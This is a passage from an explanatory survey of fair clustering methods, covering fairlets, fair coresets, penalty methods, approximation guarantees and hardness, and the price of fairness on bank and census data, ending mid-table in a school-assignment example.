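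A point's distance to its final centre is at most its distance to the representative plus the representative's distance to the centre. For k-center, this gives a factor of 1 + 2 = 3. For k-median, Chierichetti and colleagues let any member of a fairlet represent it and state a factor of 1 + rho, about 3.73 with the best ordinary algorithm of the time. However, *Scalable Fair Clustering* (Backurs, Indyk and colleagues, 2019) proves only 1 + 2·rho for pairs with arbitrary representatives, because the representatives may be the points furthest from their centres, and each counts twice. An analyst can recover 1 + rho by running step 3 once with all the red points as representatives and once with all the blue ones, then keeping the result with the smaller total distance. The two sets' weighted distances to the fair optimum's centres add up to twice the fair optimum's total distance, so at least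 one set's weighted distance is no greater than that total.

If clusters only need a balance of at least 1/t, a fairlet can have one point of one colour and up to t of the other. A minimum-cost flow links red and blue points so that every point has between one and t links and the total distance is as small as possible. It never links two points that both have other partners, because dropping that link would reduce the total. The links therefore form stars, with one point in the middle and up to t around it, and these stars are the fairlets. They are good but not necessarily the best, because the flow counts only distances between colours, while a fairlet's best representative may be one of several red points that lie close together. Finding the best fairlets is NP-hard for every t of 3 or more. The flow's fairlets give approximation factors of 4 for k-center and t + 2.73 for k-median, which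 is 4.73 for a balance of one half.

For k-means, *Fair Coresets and Streaming Algorithms for Fair k-means* (Schmidt, Schwiegelshohn and Sohler, 2018) sets the cost of a pair to half the squared distance between its points and uses their midpoint as the representative.

The method pairs points before clustering them, which can increase the sum of squared distances to the cluster centres. Suppose 50 red and 50 blue points lie at (0, 0), another red point at (10, 0) and another blue point at (−1, 10), with k = 2 and every cluster half red. The fair optimum puts the two distant points in one cluster and everything else in the other, for a sum of 110.5, half the squared distance of 221 between the distant points. But the matching with the smallest total squared distance pairs each distant point with one at (0, 0), since 100 + 101 is less than 221. The best clustering of these fairlets into two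 clusters has a sum of 149.5, about 35% above the fair optimum. Solving fair assignment again for the resulting centres doesn't change the clusters.

Fairlets also rely on the merging property, so they do not carry over to MR-fairness. For more than two groups, Song and colleagues give a version that requires groups of equal size and equal shares in every cluster. It matches every pair of groups, then builds the fairlets around the group whose matchings have the lowest total cost. The cost of these fairlets is at most twice that of the optimal fair clustering.

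### Fairlets for millions of points

Matching has to consider a link between every red point and every blue point. In Schmidt and colleagues' tests, 26,000 points produced 169 million links, and matching needed more than 32 gigabytes of memory. Backurs and colleagues avoid the links by counting points in grid cells.

1. Lay a grid over the data with a random shift, and divide each cell into smaller cells until every point has its own.
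2. Start with the largest cell. Take as few points as possible out of its sub-cells so that the remaining points in each sub-cell meet the ratio, and so do the removed points together.
3. Form fairlets from the removed points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 inside every sub-cell.

Suppose every fairlet must be half red, and a cell has one sub-cell with 6 red and 4 blue points and another with 2 red and 4 blue. Two red points from the first sub-cell and two blue points from the second form two fairlets. The remaining points form pairs within their own sub-cells.

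The algorithm needs only the counts, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of points. On 2,458,285 census records with 25 features and k = 20, it made the fairlets in just under six minutes and finished in 12.5 minutes total.

The algorithm's speed comes with a weaker approximation guarantee. Step 2 arbitrarily picks which points to remove, and a grid line can separate two points that lie close together. The approximation factor therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of points and with the number of features. It also contains the term r⁸ + b⁸ for fairlets with r points from one group and b from the other, which is 257 even for a ratio of one to two. The algorithm handles only two groups and the k-median objective.

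### Coresets

A coreset is a small set of weighted points that gives nearly the same clustering cost as the full data for every choice of k centres. It represents each group with separate points, for example one for 300 women and another at the same place for 200 men, whereas a fairlet combines the groups in a balanced set.

When clusters must meet required colour shares, summaries that are accurate under the ordinary definition for separate parts of a dataset may be inaccurate when combined. This matters because large datasets often arrive in pieces or sit on several machines. Suppose the first half of a dataset has four red points on the left and four blue points 100 units to the right, and every cluster must be half red. Every clustering then costs about 8 × 50² = 20,000, so a summary that shifts points by one unit hardly changes the cost. The second half has the same layout with the colours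 exchanged. In the combined data, each side has four red and four blue points, so making each side a cluster costs almost nothing, and the one-unit shifts may account for most of the cost.

Schmidt and colleagues solve this with a stricter definition. For any set of k centres and any table of how many members of each group each centre receives, the lowest-cost assignment that matches the table must cost nearly the same on the summary as on the full data, to within a fraction ε. A rule on shares only determines which tables are allowed, so one summary works for every minimum and maximum. In the example, the definition covers the table that gives one centre only red points and the other only blue. Matching that table costs almost nothing on the first half, so the definition rules out the one-unit shifts. Summaries that meet this definition can be combined safely.

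To build a summary, the algorithm moves nearby points to shared locations, keeping the total squared movement to at most ε²/16 of the cost of the ordinary optimum. It then puts one weighted point per group at each location. With ε = 0.1, the square root of the total squared movement is at most 2.5% of the square root of any clustering's cost. By the triangle inequality, that cost therefore changes by a factor between 0.975² and 1.025², or about 5% either way.

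The summary is at most the size of an ordinary coreset times the number of groups. With several sensitive features, each combination needs its own group, so two sexes and five races can make the summary up to ten times as large as an ordinary coreset. The theoretical size also grows exponentially with the number of features.

Schmidt and colleagues used summaries with 200 points per cluster in their experiments. On samples of 500 to 5,000 records with k = 2, clustering the summary instead of the sample raised the cost by at most 3.5%. The running time depended much more on k than on the number of records, so they could run a fair version of Lloyd's algorithm on all 94,116 records of their diabetes dataset. Song and colleagues note that later constructions, including a 2019 one by Huang and colleagues, give summaries whose size depends on k and ε but not on the number of records.

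A coreset shrinks the problem, but an algorithm that enforces the shares must still cluster the summary. The result can be very accurate when k is small. *On Coresets for Fair Clustering in Metric and Euclidean Spaces* (2020) solves fair assignment exactly in time exponential only in k and the number of group combinations, and uses its coresets to obtain (1 + ε)-approximations for several clustering problems.

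### Adding unfairness to the cost

Penalty methods drop the share constraint and instead minimise the clustering cost plus a weight times some measure of unfairness. Mantuano and colleagues trace these methods from Abraham and colleagues (2019) through Ziko and colleagues (2021) to later work, and object that the weight gives "only coarse and indirect control" over fairness.

The six points on a line show why. With centres at 1 and 10, the minimum costs are 4, 130 and 211 for assignments whose lowest shares are zero, a third and a half. If the penalty is a weight w times the gap between a half and the lowest share, the penalised costs are 4 + w/2, 130 + w/6 and 211.

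For every weight below 378, the method returns the assignment with no representation. Between 378 and 486 it returns the one with shares of a third, and above 486 the one with equal numbers. An analyst can't tell from the number 378 alone that it corresponds to a third, and if they measured the same distances in units ten times smaller, the two thresholds would be 37,800 and 48,600. Some levels of fairness may also be unreachable at any weight. If the middle assignment had a clustering objective of 150 instead of 130, one of the other two would have a lower penalised objective at every weight.

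A penalty method therefore does not guarantee any particular alpha. An analyst who needs a group to make up at least 25% of every cluster has to try different weights until the result meets that threshold. The method still returns a clustering when the constraint is impossible to meet, and running it with several weights shows the trade-off between clustering cost and fairness.

### From 9 to 5

Methods with guarantees can be compared by their approximation factors. Most use an ordinary k-means algorithm with factor rho as a subroutine. When the number of features is fixed, a local search that repeatedly swaps a few centres brings rho as close to 1 as desired in polynomial time. The table therefore gives each factor at rho = 1, leaving out an arbitrarily small ε.

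| Method | Factor | At rho = 1 | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bera and colleagues | (2 + √rho)² | 9 | Any, with overlaps |
| Song and colleagues, fairlets | 2 + 6·rho | 8 | Equal sizes and equal shares |
| Schmidt and colleagues, fairlets | 5.5·rho + 1 | 6.5 | Two groups, half each |
| Song and colleagues, relaxation | 1 + 4·rho | 5 | Any, with overlaps |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2·rho + 1 | 3 | Any, with overlaps |

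The two fairlet methods assign each point to a single cluster and meet the required shares exactly. The other three first split points between clusters, and rounding then causes small violations of the shares.

To take the groups into account when choosing the centres, Song and colleagues temporarily drop the limit on the number of clusters.

1. Build a large set of candidate centres that contains a point close to the mean of every possible subset of the data.
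2. Solve fair assignment to all the candidates with a linear program. This gives many small clusters, called fragments, that each meet the shares.
3. Move each candidate to the mean of its fragment.
4. Run ordinary k-means on these means, weighting each by the size of its fragment.
5. Solve fair assignment to the k resulting centres.

The fragments generalise fairlets. They work for any bounds and for overlapping groups, and they may contain parts of points. The candidates include a good centre for every cluster of the fair optimum, so the fragments' cost is at most slightly more than F, the cost of the fair optimum. Assigning each whole fragment to its nearest final centre keeps the shares within bounds and adds only the k-means cost of the fragment means.

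Comparing the fragment means with the fair optimum's centres bounds that added cost. For each point in a fragment, the distance from the fragment's mean to the point's optimal centre is at most the distance from the mean to the point plus the distance from the point to that centre. The squared distances of each kind sum to about F, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the squares of the combined distances sum to at most about (√F + √F)² = 4F. The ordinary k-means algorithm may miss its optimum by a factor of rho, so the total is at most about F + 4·rho·F.

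This argument also improves the bound for Schmidt and colleagues' fairlets. The minimum-cost pairs cost at most F, so their algorithm has a factor of 1 + 4·rho, which is 5 when rho = 1. It keeps points whole and the shares exact.

### The 2026 algorithm

The bound of 4F is reached only if replacing the points by their fragment means moves nearly all of them away from their centres in the fair optimum. Suppose a point at 0 on a line belongs to a fragment with its mean at 3. If the point's centre in the fair optimum is at −5, replacing the point by the mean increases the squared distance to that centre from 25 to 64. If the centre is at 5, the squared distance falls from 25 to 4.

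Cheng and colleagues prevent this without locating the optimal centres. For each point, they average the means of the fragments that share it and measure the distance from the point to this average. The drift is the sum of the squares of these distances. A point at 0 split equally between fragments with means at 3 and −3 adds nothing to the drift, while one split between two fragments with means at 3 adds 9, although both points add the same amount to the cost of the fragments.

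The algorithm minimises the cost of the fragments plus rho/(1 + rho) times the drift. Because the drift is quadratic, a single linear program can't find the minimum. But the objective is convex over mixtures of two solutions, so a sequence of linear programs can approach the minimum.

1. Build a set of candidate centres and solve fair assignment to all of them, as Song and colleagues do.
2. Solve a linear program for the set of fair fragments that would reduce the penalised cost fastest.
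3. Mix a small proportion of this new solution into the current one. The mixture still meets the shares, because scaling a cluster doesn't change its shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new solution gives more than a tiny improvement.
5. Run ordinary k-means once on the weighted means of the fragments.
6. Solve fair assignment to the resulting k centres. Routing each fragment whole to its nearest centre is one such assignment, so the optimal one costs no more.

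With rho = 1, the proof is short. Write C for the cost of the fragments, D for the drift and A for the alignment, which is positive when points move away from their optimal centres overall and negative when they move towards them. By the same reasoning as before, the final cost is at most C + (C + F + 2A). The fair optimum is itself one of the solutions that step 3 could mix in. Mixing it in moves the points back towards their optimal centres, which reduces the drift quickly if A is large. If no mixture improves the objective any more, then C + D + A ≤ F. Replacing A by its upper limit gives

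$$2C + F + 2A \;\le\; 2C + F + 2(F - C - D) \;=\; 3F - 2D$$

The cost of the fragments cancels out, so the result has a cost at most three times the fair optimum. For general rho and a finite number of steps, the factor is 2·rho + 1 + ε. The rounding to whole points described earlier doesn't raise the cost, but the shares may then be off by a few people.

The proof uses only the fact that each constraint is a linear inequality on one cluster that still holds after scaling and adding. The algorithm therefore also works for rules such as one mentor for every three trainees in each project team, or a limit on the average income in each cluster. It doesn't work for MR-fairness, which constrains how many clusters represent a group.

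The algorithm is a theoretical result, and Cheng and colleagues report no experiments. With rho = 1 and ε = 0.3, their analysis allows up to 57,600 rounds, each with a linear program whose size grows with the square of the number of points. They didn't try to optimise the constants in their analysis, so a practical version might need far fewer rounds, but as it stands the algorithm is unlikely to compete with MiniReL or MPFC on speed.

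The improvement also matters for data with many features, where rho can't be close to 1. For that case, the best factor for ordinary k-means that Cheng and colleagues cite is 3 + ln 2, or about 3.69. If an algorithm with this factor also handles weighted points, the new method guarantees a factor of 8.4, compared with 15.4 for the repair and 15.8 for Song and colleagues' relaxation.

### Why no general algorithm can beat 3

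Cheng and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor below 3, even for points on a line. Dynamic programming solves ordinary k-means on a line exactly in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes entirely from the share constraints.

The proof starts from label cover, a puzzle on a network whose vertices are split into two sides. Each vertex must choose a label from a list, and each link between the sides specifies which label on one side goes with which label on the other. It is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some choice of labels satisfies every link from puzzles in which no choice satisfies more than a tiny fraction of the links.

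In the clustering version, each label of a vertex on the first side becomes a pair of points one unit apart, each of weight M. For a vertex with ten labels, zero clustering cost would require 20 centres, but the limit on k leaves only 19. One pair must therefore share a centre at its midpoint, which adds 2M · (½)² = M/2 to the clustering cost. The label of that pair is the one assigned to the vertex. Requiring certain groups to make up at least half of every cluster makes the labels assigned to linked vertices depend on each other.

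If some choice satisfies every link, every vertex on the first side can choose a single label and add M/2 to the clustering objective. If not, the groups force most of these vertices to split their choice over many labels. A pair that carries a fraction t of the choice adds at least M·t/(1 + t), even with two centres of its own. If a vertex splits its choice equally over ten labels, the pair with one centre adds at least M/2 and the other nine together add at least 9 × 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.82 times M. These lower bounds total about 1.32M, or 2.6 times M/2. The ratio is 2.96 with 100 labels and approaches 3 as the number of labels grows. An algorithm with a guaranteed factor below 3 could therefore distinguish the two kinds of puzzle.

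This result concerns the worst case, and the hard instances are very unlike customer records. They have many overlapping groups, several for each link of the network, and each group must make up at least half of every cluster. In these instances, k also grows with the size of the puzzle. The proof therefore does not rule out a factor below 3 for two sexes or five racial groups. For small k, a factor of 1 + ε is already possible with algorithms whose running time is exponential only in k.

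Approximation factors also don't predict costs on real data. The repair by Bera and colleagues has a factor of at least 9, yet it added at most 6% to the k-means cost on their credit-card records. The factors help rule out very high costs on unusual data, but an analyst choosing a method for a particular dataset learns more from running the methods and comparing their costs.

### Quotas for the centres as well

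In some applications, who the centres are also matters. If each cluster of voters sends one of its members to a committee, the centres form the committee, which can be unbalanced even when every cluster is balanced. Funk, Hennes and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Factor Approximations for Doubly Constrained Fair k-Center, k-Median and k-Means*, combine the bounds on each group's share of every cluster with a quota of centres for each group. They require the centres to be data points and assume that each person belongs to one group.

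Their method uses an existing algorithm to choose k centres that meet the quotas. Separately, it solves a linear program for a fractional clustering that meets the shares but ignores the quotas. It then reroutes the fractional clusters to the chosen centres and ensures that every centre receives some points, since an empty centre would count toward a quota without representing any points. Finally, it uses a flow to assign each point to a single centre, with an additive violation of at most 2.

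| Objective | Factor for the quota algorithm | Factor for both constraints |
|---|---|---|
| k-center | 3 | 4 |
| k-median | 7.081 | 10.081 |
| k-means, any distances | 256 | 325.06 |
| k-means, straight-line distances | 64 | 101.11 |

The k-center factor improves on an earlier factor of 8, while the k-median and k-means factors are the first constants with a polynomial running time. The k-means factors are too large to reassure anyone about a particular clustering, but most of their size comes from the first step. With γ for the factor of the quota algorithm, the combined factor for k-means is

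$$\left(\sqrt{1 + (\sqrt{\gamma}+1)^2} + 1\right)^2$$

If the quota algorithm were exact (γ = 1), the combined guarantee would be about 10.5. A better algorithm for choosing diverse centres would therefore improve it without any change to the part that enforces the shares.

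## What representation costs in clustering quality

Approximation factors compare an algorithm's result with the best fair clustering. They leave open how much more the best fair clustering costs than the best clustering of any kind. That ratio is the price of fairness, which Dickerson and colleagues define as

$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{\text{cost of the best clustering that meets the constraint}}{\text{cost of the best clustering without it}}$$

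The price can't be below 1, because the best clustering that meets the constraint can't have a lower objective than the best clustering overall. A price of 1 means the constraint doesn't increase the objective, and a price of 1.15 means it increases the objective by 15%. The price is calculated over the whole dataset, so a low value can hide large increases in distance for a few people.

For k-means, the ratio normally compares total squared distances. If the total rises by 15%, the typical (root-mean-square) distance rises by only about 7%. This matters when comparing papers, because Bera and colleagues and Esmaeili and colleagues both define the k-means objective as the square root of the total.

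### Why the price has no upper limit

Esmaeili and colleagues illustrate the problem with a red group and a blue group that move apart while every cluster must be half red and half blue. An ordinary clustering gives each group its own clusters, so its cost stays the same as the gap widens. A fair clustering has to join points across the gap, so its cost grows without limit.

In the earlier example, with red points at 0, 1 and 2 and blue points at 9, 10 and 11, the ordinary cost is 4. If each colour must make up at least a third of each cluster, the cost rises to 97⅓, about 24 times as much. If each must make up half, the best clustering is {0, 1, 9, 10} and {2, 11}, which costs 122.5, about 31 times the ordinary cost. If the blue points move 90 units further away, the ordinary cost is still 4, but the half-and-half cost rises to 14,702.5, about 3,700 times as much.

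For k-means with exact proportions, the distances between the group means put a floor under the cost. Write m_g for the mean position of group g and m for the mean of all the points. Then every clustering that reproduces the overall shares in each cluster costs at least

$$\sum_g |X_g|\,\lVert m_g - m\rVert^2$$

A cluster's cost is at least what it would be if each group's members all sat at that group's mean within the cluster. The offset from the cluster's centre to that mean is a vector that can vary between clusters. Because every cluster has the same group shares, the average of these offsets, weighted by cluster size, equals the offset from m to m_g. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, which gives the floor. For the six points, the floor is 121.5, just below the optimum of 122.5.

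The ordinary cost falls towards zero as k grows, but the floor stays the same, so when the groups have different means, requiring exact proportions tends to raise the cost by more as the number of clusters increases. An analyst can compute the floor in seconds, before running any clustering algorithm. If it is well above the ordinary cost, exact proportions will raise the cost a lot.

A floor of zero doesn't guarantee a low price, though. Suppose 50 red points lie at each of two opposite corners of a square and 50 blue points at each of the other two. Both groups have their mean at the center of the square, so the floor is zero. With k = 4, the ordinary clustering has zero cost and every half-and-half clustering has a positive cost, so the price is infinite.

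### Twenty-one points with a known optimum

On real data, neither cost in the definition can usually be computed exactly. Mantuano and colleagues came close with two artificial datasets, each with 21 points in the plane divided into three groups of seven. In one dataset, they drew all the points from a single bell-shaped distribution, so group membership was unrelated to position. In the other, they drew each group from its own distribution. Every cluster had to contain equal numbers of points from the three groups.

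| k | One distribution: ordinary | Fair | Price | Separate distributions: ordinary | Fair | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.756 | 1.948 | 1.11 | 1.905 | 3.013 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1.157 | 1.173 | 1.01 | 0.868 | 2.859 | 3.29 |
| 4 | 0.753 | 0.874 | 1.16 | 0.652 | 2.783 | 4.27 |
| 5 | 0.509 | 0.721 | 1.42 | 0.468 | 2.723 | 5.82 |

With three clusters, full balance raises the clustering cost by 1.4% when the groups share a distribution and more than triples it when they don't. In the separated data, the fair cost falls by only a tenth as k grows from 2 to 5, while the ordinary cost falls by three quarters. This is consistent with full balance imposing a minimum cost that adding clusters can't reduce.

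Equal representation also worsens the clustering when the groups share a distribution, and the price of 1.42 at k = 5 comes from the small number of people in each cluster. Equal shares force every cluster to have 3, 6 or 9 members, whereas an ordinary clustering can use any sizes and ignore which groups neighboring people belong to. With large clusters this effect mostly disappears. In a cluster of 1,000 people from a shared distribution, each group's share would rarely be more than about three percentage points from a third, so requiring a minimum slightly below a third would worsen the clustering by almost nothing. The very low price at k = 3 is probably partly luck, given the higher prices on either side.

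The fair costs are proven optima except for the separated data with k = 4 and k = 5, where the exact solver showed only that the optimum is at least 49% and 26%, respectively, of the cost in the table. The true ratio of fair to ordinary cost at k = 4 could therefore be between about 2.1 and 4.3. The ordinary costs are the lowest from 100 runs of Lloyd's algorithm, which for 21 points are very likely optimal.

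### Bank customers and census records

The most useful measurements on real data come from the Portuguese bank's 40,004 married and single customers. The dataset's balance is 0.47. Mantuano and colleagues set target balances of about 0.47, 0.42 and 0.33, which require single customers to make up at least 31.7%, 29.7% and 24.8% of every cluster. The table gives the clustering costs for MPFC, which solves an integer program in each round, and for the fairlet method of Backurs and colleagues, adapted to k-means.

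| k | Ordinary cost | Ordinary balance | MPFC, target 0.33 | MPFC, target 0.42 | MPFC, target 0.47 | Fairlets, target 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,396 | 0.46 | 2,396 | 2,396 | 2,397 | 2,426 |
| 5 | 1,326 | 0.10 | 1,361 (+3%) | 1,380 (+4%) | 1,389 (+5%) | 1,831 |
| 10 | 824 | 0.09 | 890 (+8%) | 930 (+13%) | 951 (+15%) | 1,525 |
| 15 | 678 | 0.07 | 741 (+9%) | 786 (+16%) | 810 (+19%) | 1,488 |

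With two clusters, the ordinary result is already nearly balanced, so the constraint changes almost nothing. With more clusters, the ordinary algorithm finds finer distinctions, some of which separate married people from single people. The loss in clustering quality therefore rises to 15% at k = 10 and 19% at k = 15. Accepting a balance of 0.33 roughly halves both losses.

The increases at large k may be slightly too high because, for the strictest target, an hour was enough for only about ten runs of MPFC at k = 10 and eight at k = 15, compared with 100 runs of Lloyd's algorithm. However, MPFC's clustering cost varied little between runs.

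In the table, the balanced clustering with 15 clusters has a clustering cost of 810, slightly less than the 824 of an ordinary clustering with ten. Someone who needs balance and can choose k freely can therefore recover the lost quality by using five more clusters.

The 2.5 million records from the 1990 US census, with sex as the sensitive feature, tell much the same story. These are the increases over the ordinary cost for MS-FlowFC, the method that places one group at a time:

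| k | Ordinary balance | Target 0.5 | Target 0.75 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0% | 3% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 1% | 6% | 11% |
| 15 | 0.36 | 3% | 9% | 16% |

Here too, 15 clusters with a balance of 0.9 score about the same on the clustering objective as ten ordinary ones. At k = 15, raising the minimum share of each sex from 33.3% to 42.9% reduces quality about as much as raising it from 42.9% to 47.4%, although the second increase is only about half as large. An organisation that insists on near-exact proportions should know that the last steps towards equal numbers lose the most quality for each gain in representation.

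### The price of majorities in some clusters

Under MR-fairness a group needs to reach its threshold in only some of the clusters, and the algorithm can choose the ones where this raises the clustering objective least. Lawless and Günlük compared their MiniReL algorithm with ordinary k-means at alpha = 0.51 on census, credit-card and voter records, with targets set by parity and by group size. In five of the six combinations the objective was close to that of ordinary k-means. The exception was the voter data under parity, where the 8% of voters who are Black need a majority in about half of the clusters. The k-median tests had the same exception. Part of the increase comes from MiniReL's small program for choosing the clusters, which raised the objective on the voter data by 7 percentage points.

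The low costs elsewhere depend partly on the freedom to make clusters of very different sizes. For the voters with k = 10, parity allows a solution that puts a single Black voter in each of five clusters and groups everyone else into five ordinary clusters, as long as these all have white majorities. The single-voter clusters have zero cost, so the total is at most the ordinary cost for k = 5, and the price is at most that cost divided by the ordinary cost for k = 10. This ratio is known for the bank customers, where it is 1.6.

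This ceiling depends on the dataset and can be infinite. In the four-point example where repairing ordinary centres failed, the ordinary cost for three clusters is zero but the fair cost isn't. Lawless and Günlük note that the optimal fair cost can be arbitrarily higher than the optimal ordinary cost.

When they also required every cluster to have at least 80% of an equal share of the points, the clustering cost was higher than with Lloyd's algorithm in every combination that remained possible, and the increase was larger than with fairness alone. Lloyd's algorithm was still run without a size rule, so the increase reflects both the size requirement and the representation requirement.

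The results for other values of alpha include violations and running times, but not the clustering objective. Ordinary k-means already met the targets for thresholds up to 0.3, so enforcing representation there should barely worsen the clustering. At higher thresholds it missed the targets badly. The finding for thresholds up to 0.3 can't apply to the voter data if the parity formula set the targets, because at alpha = 0.3 the formula requires 30% Black voters in every cluster, which is impossible in a county where they make up 8%.

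### Why a measured ratio is not the price

The definition compares two optimal costs, but experiments compare the results of two heuristics, either of which can miss its optimum. A poor solution from the fair method raises the measured ratio, and a poor solution from the ordinary method lowers it. Esmaeili and colleagues acknowledge that the k-means++ cost in their experiments is only a proxy for the lowest possible cost.

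The error can be large on the bank data. At k = 10 and the same target, the increase is 85% with the fairlet method and 15% with MPFC. The true price of fairness is at most about 15% if Lloyd's algorithm found the ordinary optimum. The other 70 points come from the fairlets. At k = 2 the fairlet cost rose when the target became looser, from 2,426 at 0.47 to 2,536 at 0.42. The method had to approximate the looser target by the ratio 335 to 792, which produces larger fairlets than the 67 to 144 it used for the stricter one.

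A cost ratio can also overstate the effect of the constraint when the ordinary clustering already meets it. With two clusters, the ordinary clustering of the census records has a balance of 0.93, above the target of 0.9. The fast method S-MPFC still returned a clustering with a 0.9% higher clustering cost, because it moves people in batches. At k = 15, the increase was 36% with S-MPFC and 16% with MS-FlowFC.

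Errors in the other direction are easier to miss. Mantuano and colleagues clustered a sample of 5,000 bank customers with k = 15. They ran the order-and-cut method with its fairness setting at zero, which amounts to ordinary clustering, and got a cost of 97.32 and a balance of 0.017. MPFC, with that balance as its target, returned a cost of 96.85. The ratio of the second cost to the first is 0.995, and it can't be below 1 if the ordinary clustering is optimal, so that clustering wasn't optimal.

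Bera and colleagues reported in 2019 that their repair raised the k-means cost by at most 15% over ordinary k-means for k up to 10, with two sensitive features at once and minimum shares at 80% of each group's overall share. Separately, they reported costs at most 15% above the optimum, based on comparing the repair with the lower bound from their benchmark linear program on samples of 600 to 1,000 people with one sensitive feature. If both percentages use their square-root definition of the k-means cost, 15% corresponds to about 32% in squared distances, which would be higher than the bank figures for MPFC.

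In the same experiments, the clustering cost was often only slightly higher when the bounds were met for two sensitive features instead of one. For k-median with k = 20 and a balance of 0.5, two fairlet methods had between 2.3 and 8.6 times the clustering cost of the repair. Some of the repair's advantage may come from the violations it permits, since one or two people are a noticeable share of a cluster when 600 people are divided into 20 clusters. But these violations are unlikely to explain a factor of eight, and the 2017 fairlet results are a poor guide to how much balance must raise the clustering cost.

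A lower bound is the best protection against such errors. Dividing the cost of a fair clustering by a lower bound on the ordinary optimum gives an upper bound on the true price of fairness. Dividing a lower bound on the fair optimum, such as the one from the group means, by the cost of an ordinary clustering gives a lower bound on that price.

### Sweeping the minimum share

The loss in clustering quality depends so much on the data that an analyst can't pick alpha sensibly from other people's results. The simplest approach is to solve the problem for several minimum shares and plot the clustering objective against them. Bera and colleagues did this with their strictness parameter δ, and the ratio of the fair objective to the ordinary one fell to 1 as the bounds loosened.

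Mantuano and colleagues tested eleven values of their tolerance on the 5,000 bank customers, with k = 10 and divorced people as a third group. The balance of MPFC's clusters rose almost in proportion to the tolerance up to 0.60, above which the constraint had no effect. Raising the balance from 0.068 to 0.161, out of a possible 0.191, increased the clustering cost by only 0.6%.

That is far below the 15% for the 40,004 customers, and the definition of balance probably explains much of the difference. With three groups, balance only loosely constrains the middle-sized one, and a target of 0.161 lets single people fall to 12% of a cluster, although they make up 28% of the sample. With only two groups and a target of 0.47, they had to stay close to their overall share. A flat curve may therefore mean that the constraint is loose, so each group's share is worth checking before concluding that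 fairness has little effect on clustering quality.

Sweeping over a penalty weight works less well. With k = 10, raising order-and-cut's fairness setting from 0 to 0.5 increased the balance from 0.068 to 0.161 and the clustering cost from 116 to 203. Raising it further to 2 lowered the balance to 0.118 and increased the cost to 218.

Even a sweep over the constraint can produce a curve with small bumps, because each point comes from a heuristic. A clustering that meets a strict minimum also meets every looser one, so at each setting the analyst should use the clustering with the lowest objective value found at that setting or any stricter one.

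### Fixing the budget instead

An organisation that knows what it can spend, but not which shares to demand, can use the capped-cost version of the problem that Esmaeili and colleagues study. Each group has a target range for its share, and its shortfall is the largest amount by which it misses that range in any cluster. They combine the groups' shortfalls in three ways:

- The utilitarian objective minimises the sum of the shortfalls.
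- The egalitarian objective minimises the largest shortfall.
- The leximin objective minimises the largest shortfall, then the second largest, and so on.

The six points show how these objectives differ. Suppose each colour should make up at least a third of each cluster and the budget is 60. Moving the red point at 2 into the blue cluster and updating both centres to the new means gives a clustering cost of 50.5. Red now makes up a quarter of that cluster, so its shortfall drops from a third to a twelfth, but the other cluster still has no blue points. The sum of the shortfalls falls while the largest stays the same, so the egalitarian objective gives no reason to make the move. Leximin makes it because the second-largest shortfall falls. With a budget of 97⅓, both shortfalls can be eliminated.

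One could instead add up the shortfalls over all clusters, so that an improvement in one cluster counts even if another can't be helped within the budget. Esmaeili and colleagues proved that this version is much harder. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an additive error that grows more slowly than n^δ, for some constant δ < 1.

The running time also depends on the objective. The method tests shortfalls in steps of 1/128 and solves one linear program per test. Under the egalitarian objective, all groups share one shortfall value, so a binary search needs about seven programs. The utilitarian objective requires searching combinations of values, which for five racial groups would take about 128⁴, or 268 million, programs. The experiments used the utilitarian objective for gender and leximin for race and age.

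On the census data, the total shortfall fell close to zero as the budget rose, and for any given budget it was lower when k was smaller. For race, some groups' shortfalls stayed high until the budget was considerably larger. Rounding to whole people can increase a shortfall by up to 2/L, where L is the size of the smallest cluster. The smallest cluster in these experiments had 159 people, so rounding added at most 1.3 percentage points.

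The budget is a hard limit only when the centres are fixed. If the algorithm also has to choose them, it uses the centres of an ordinary clustering, and the guarantee allows up to (2 + rho) times the budget to match the fairness achievable within it. Under the square-root definition of the objective, this is at least nine times the budget in squared distances. An organisation that can't exceed its limit should choose the centres first, then apply the limit to the assignment.

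### Computing the whole frontier

A sweep or a budget gives only a few points on the trade-off. The full trade-off is the Pareto frontier, the set of clusterings for which any reduction in cost also reduces balance. Hakim and colleagues (2024), whose work Mantuano and colleagues review, compute the exact frontier for fixed centres by dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a problem from the solutions to smaller ones. With centres from an ordinary clustering, this method approximates the frontier for the full problem.

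*A Stochastic Alternating Balance k-Means Algorithm for Fair Clustering* (2021) approximates the frontier without fixing the centres. The algorithm divides its updates between lowering the k-means objective and raising the balance, and keeps a list of the best compromises found so far. On an artificial dataset with two clusters, the list covered a wide range of compromises, while a competing penalty method returned the fairest solution at every weight and so showed nothing of the trade-off. On the Adult census data, the list was more spread out than the penalty method's results but of slightly lower quality. On the bank data, it was better in both spread and quality.

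Even an exact frontier can overstate how much representation raises the clustering cost if the centres are fixed. For the six points with centres at 1 and 10, the three assignments on the frontier have costs of 4, 130 and 211. Once the centres move to the means of their clusters, the costs are 4, 97⅓ and 122.5. The cost of the assignment with equal numbers falls from about 53 times the lowest cost to about 31 times, so it is worth moving the centres for each clustering on the frontier before choosing one.

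## Whether meeting the constraint helps the group

Dickerson and colleagues argue that a person's benefit from a clustering depends on the distance to the assigned centre and on what the cluster receives, such as a good school or a job advertisement. For a given outcome, the benefit falls as the distance grows. A minimum share constrains only who is in each cluster, not the distance or the quality of the outcome. The price of fairness measures distance, but only as a total over everybody. A clustering can therefore meet every bound and still leave the protected group worse off than an ordinary clustering would.

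### Two neighbourhoods and two schools

The paper's main example is school assignment. In its drawing, ordinary clustering gives short journeys but leaves two schools with only blue pupils. Requiring every school to be half blue and half red makes most pupils in both groups travel much further.

Suppose 200 blue pupils live in one neighbourhood and 200 red pupils live in another 10 km away, and the city opens two schools. Travel within a neighbourhood counts as zero. A red and a blue pupil who attend the same school on the road between the neighbourhoods travel a combined 10 km. If both schools are half red and half blue, the pupils can be divided into 200 such pairs, so they travel 2,000 km in total wherever on the road the schools are.

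| Plan | Average journey, blue | Average journey, red | Total |
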